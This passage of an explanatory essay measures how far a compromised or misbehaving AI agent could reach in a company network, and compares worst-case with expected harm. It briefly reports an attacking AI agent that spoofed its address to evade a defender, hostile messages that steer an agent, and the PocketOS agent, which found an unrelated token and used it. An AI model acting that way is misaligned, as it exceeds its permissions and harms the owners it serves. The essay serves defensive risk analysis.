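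A reach score also doesn't account for anyone who might intervene. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an attacking AI agent on simulated networks. In an enterprise network with no live defender, the attacker gained full control of 11 of 13 machines. In a different scenario, where an AI defender responded to the attack, the attacker took over none. It spent about six hours trying to get around the defences, using methods such as faking its network address, before the researchers ended the exercise. The two networks weren't the same, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to the defender.

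Defences can also add edges to the graph. In another run, the attacker found that the defender's monitoring system still had its default password, and used that system to get into other machines. The graph needs to include any monitoring software that can run commands on the machines it monitors.

The attacker's ability also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson spent 1,700 hours testing four automated attack programs in one simulated environment. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, Caldera 7%, and Infection Monkey none. A forecast based on either of the weaker programs would have badly underestimated Lore. An upper limit based on reach stays valid as attackers improve, provided the graph already includes the edges they learn to use.

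### The same reach in three kinds of failure

H could do harm because a thief has copied its credential or because someone has hidden hostile instructions in a helpdesk request. It could also do harm without an outside attacker, by making a mistake or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. In all of these cases, the forward search starts from H and finds the same resources, so the worst case is the same. Payroll and the customer database are lost, and T is under hostile control.

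The likelihood of harm differs because a credential thief and an AI agent face different obstacles. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers no protection against a thief, who can use the credential without the model's cooperation. The thief has to steal the credential and use it without being noticed, but can choose the most valuable target and work patiently towards it.

An attacker who steers H with a hostile message has to get past the model's refusals, perhaps at every step. But this attacker doesn't have to steal anything, and H's job is to read messages. The attacker can keep rewording the request until it works or somebody notices.

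An agent is less likely to follow a long path by mistake, because it isn't trying to reach the end. H seems much more likely to delete payroll records with one bad command than to complete every step to T by accident. Still, the PocketOS agent took several steps towards a harmful result when it searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is more like the thief. It can plan a path, and it already has legitimate access and knows how the company works. Companies have little data for estimating how often this will happen.

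The table shows how some safeguards would affect each kind of failure.

| Safeguard | Stolen credential | Hostile message | Mistake or wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse more harmful requests | No effect | Less likely | Possibly less likely |
| Make H's credential work only on H's own server | Less likely | No effect | No effect |
| Make payroll deletions reversible for 48 hours | Less harmful | Less harmful | Less harmful |
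| Remove Mara's login from H | Cuts off payroll, the database and T | Same | Same |

Only the last change lowers H's reach score. It works regardless of who or what is directing the agent, which is the strongest practical reason for measuring reach. The change in the second row could be just as worthwhile if theft is the main danger, but it would not improve the score.

### Worst-case and expected harm

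To calculate expected harm, the company multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the average loss when it happens, then adds up the results. The figures below are invented, and the losses use the same scale as the company's total value of 25.

| Failure of H | Chance in a year | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | 1% | 20 | 0.20 |
| Hostile message | 5% | 6 | 0.30 |
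| Mistake | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 0.90 |

On these figures, the company should deal with mistakes first, perhaps by adding a confirmation step or better backups. If the chance of theft is 5% instead of 1%, the expected loss from theft rises to 1.00 and theft becomes the priority. The order of repairs therefore depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate.

One Microsoft product scores attack paths by the likelihood that someone will exploit them and the potential impact, using factors that include the path's complexity. The score helps a team choose among thousands of findings, but an estimate of likelihood can go out of date quickly. A path that looked too complicated for most intruders in 2025 may be manageable for an AI agent in 2026.

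Worst-case scores don't require these estimates, but they are the same for all seven exposed principals. A company guided only by worst cases would also have to refuse D the administrator role it needs.

The worst case is best used to limit what a company lets any one agent reach, especially when the company could not survive the loss. Expected harm is more useful for deciding which agents within that limit to fix first, and where to monitor access that has to remain. Mistakes are the easiest part of expected harm to estimate, because a company can count them in its own logs. When the company has no basis for a probability, as with an agent that deliberately pursues the wrong goal, it is safer to rely on the worst case than to guess a small probability that makes the expected harm of a disaster look minor.

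### Evidence from attacks and breaches

No published study appears to test whether organisations with higher exposure scores suffer more breaches, or whether red teams (people hired to attack a network as a test) break into them more easily. In the 1990s, the LAAS researchers thought real attacks were too rare for this kind of comparison.

The 2025 SpecterOps report includes "War Stories" from the company's red-team work, which describe small configuration decisions that combined into attack paths. The stories are evidence that such paths exist in real companies and that skilled people can use them. They don't compare companies with high and low scores, so they can't show that the score predicts anything.

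The closest direct test is Sommestad and Sandström's *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (2015). Two Swedish defence teams spent 48 hours attacking 199 virtual machines belonging to eight invented organisations. The researchers compared the results with MulVAL's predictions of which machines an attacker could take full control of. MulVAL is a tool that builds attack graphs from a scan for software flaws.

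| Prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had rated "impossible" to compromise as one it had rated "possible". The 74 "possible" machines they didn't take over aren't necessarily prediction errors, because the teams might have taken over some of them with more time. The 34 "impossible" machines they did take over are clear errors.

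In all 34 cases, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner had missed. Adding those flaws to the data corrected only seven predictions. MulVAL also modeled network attacks as giving an intruder an ordinary user's privileges, when these attacks gave full control. With both errors corrected, MulVAL classified all 40 successful attacks as possible, though this is partly because the researchers had added the flaws that the attackers used.

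Sommestad and Sandström also tried a looser standard, which counted a machine as vulnerable if an intruder could run code on it with any level of privilege. With the missing flaws added, this standard covered all 40 successful attacks too, but it also counted as vulnerable the vast majority of machines that nobody had taken over. It therefore gives a safer upper limit but is little help in deciding what to repair.

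MulVAL's graph mostly covered software flaws, so the test doesn't measure the accuracy of graphs like BloodHound's. Those may be more accurate, because software can read permission settings directly instead of inferring which flaws a machine has. But the two errors closely resemble those in the PocketOS incident, where the owner didn't know the agent could get the token and underestimated what the token could do.

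Later work leaves the question open. *coreLang validation* describes a project at the Swedish university KTH that compared simulated attacks with expert judgements, data from penetration-testing training and random guesses, but not with real breaches. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents a newer attack-graph simulator without testing how well it predicts attacks. The paper does check its assumption that false alarms are spread evenly across a network, and finds it wrong.

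Two studies that did not use attack paths show that security measurements can be checked against real outcomes. *Risky Business* (2019) measured organisations from the outside and found a strong relationship between peer-to-peer file sharing and infection by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations before and after they improved their security. Incidents fell by 35% on average, and tended to fall more in organisations whose scores improved more (a correlation of 0.75). The sample is small, and some of the decline could have happened anyway, particularly if organisations acted after an unusually bad period.

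A test of exposure could start red teams or AI agents from randomly chosen accounts on a copy of a company's network. If they reached tier zero from Dan's account in the example company, they would prove that the graph was missing an edge. A failure from Alice's account would prove much less, because the attacker might have lacked skill or time. Failures from accounts outside the exposed set would gradually build confidence in the limit, but even after 100 independent failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.
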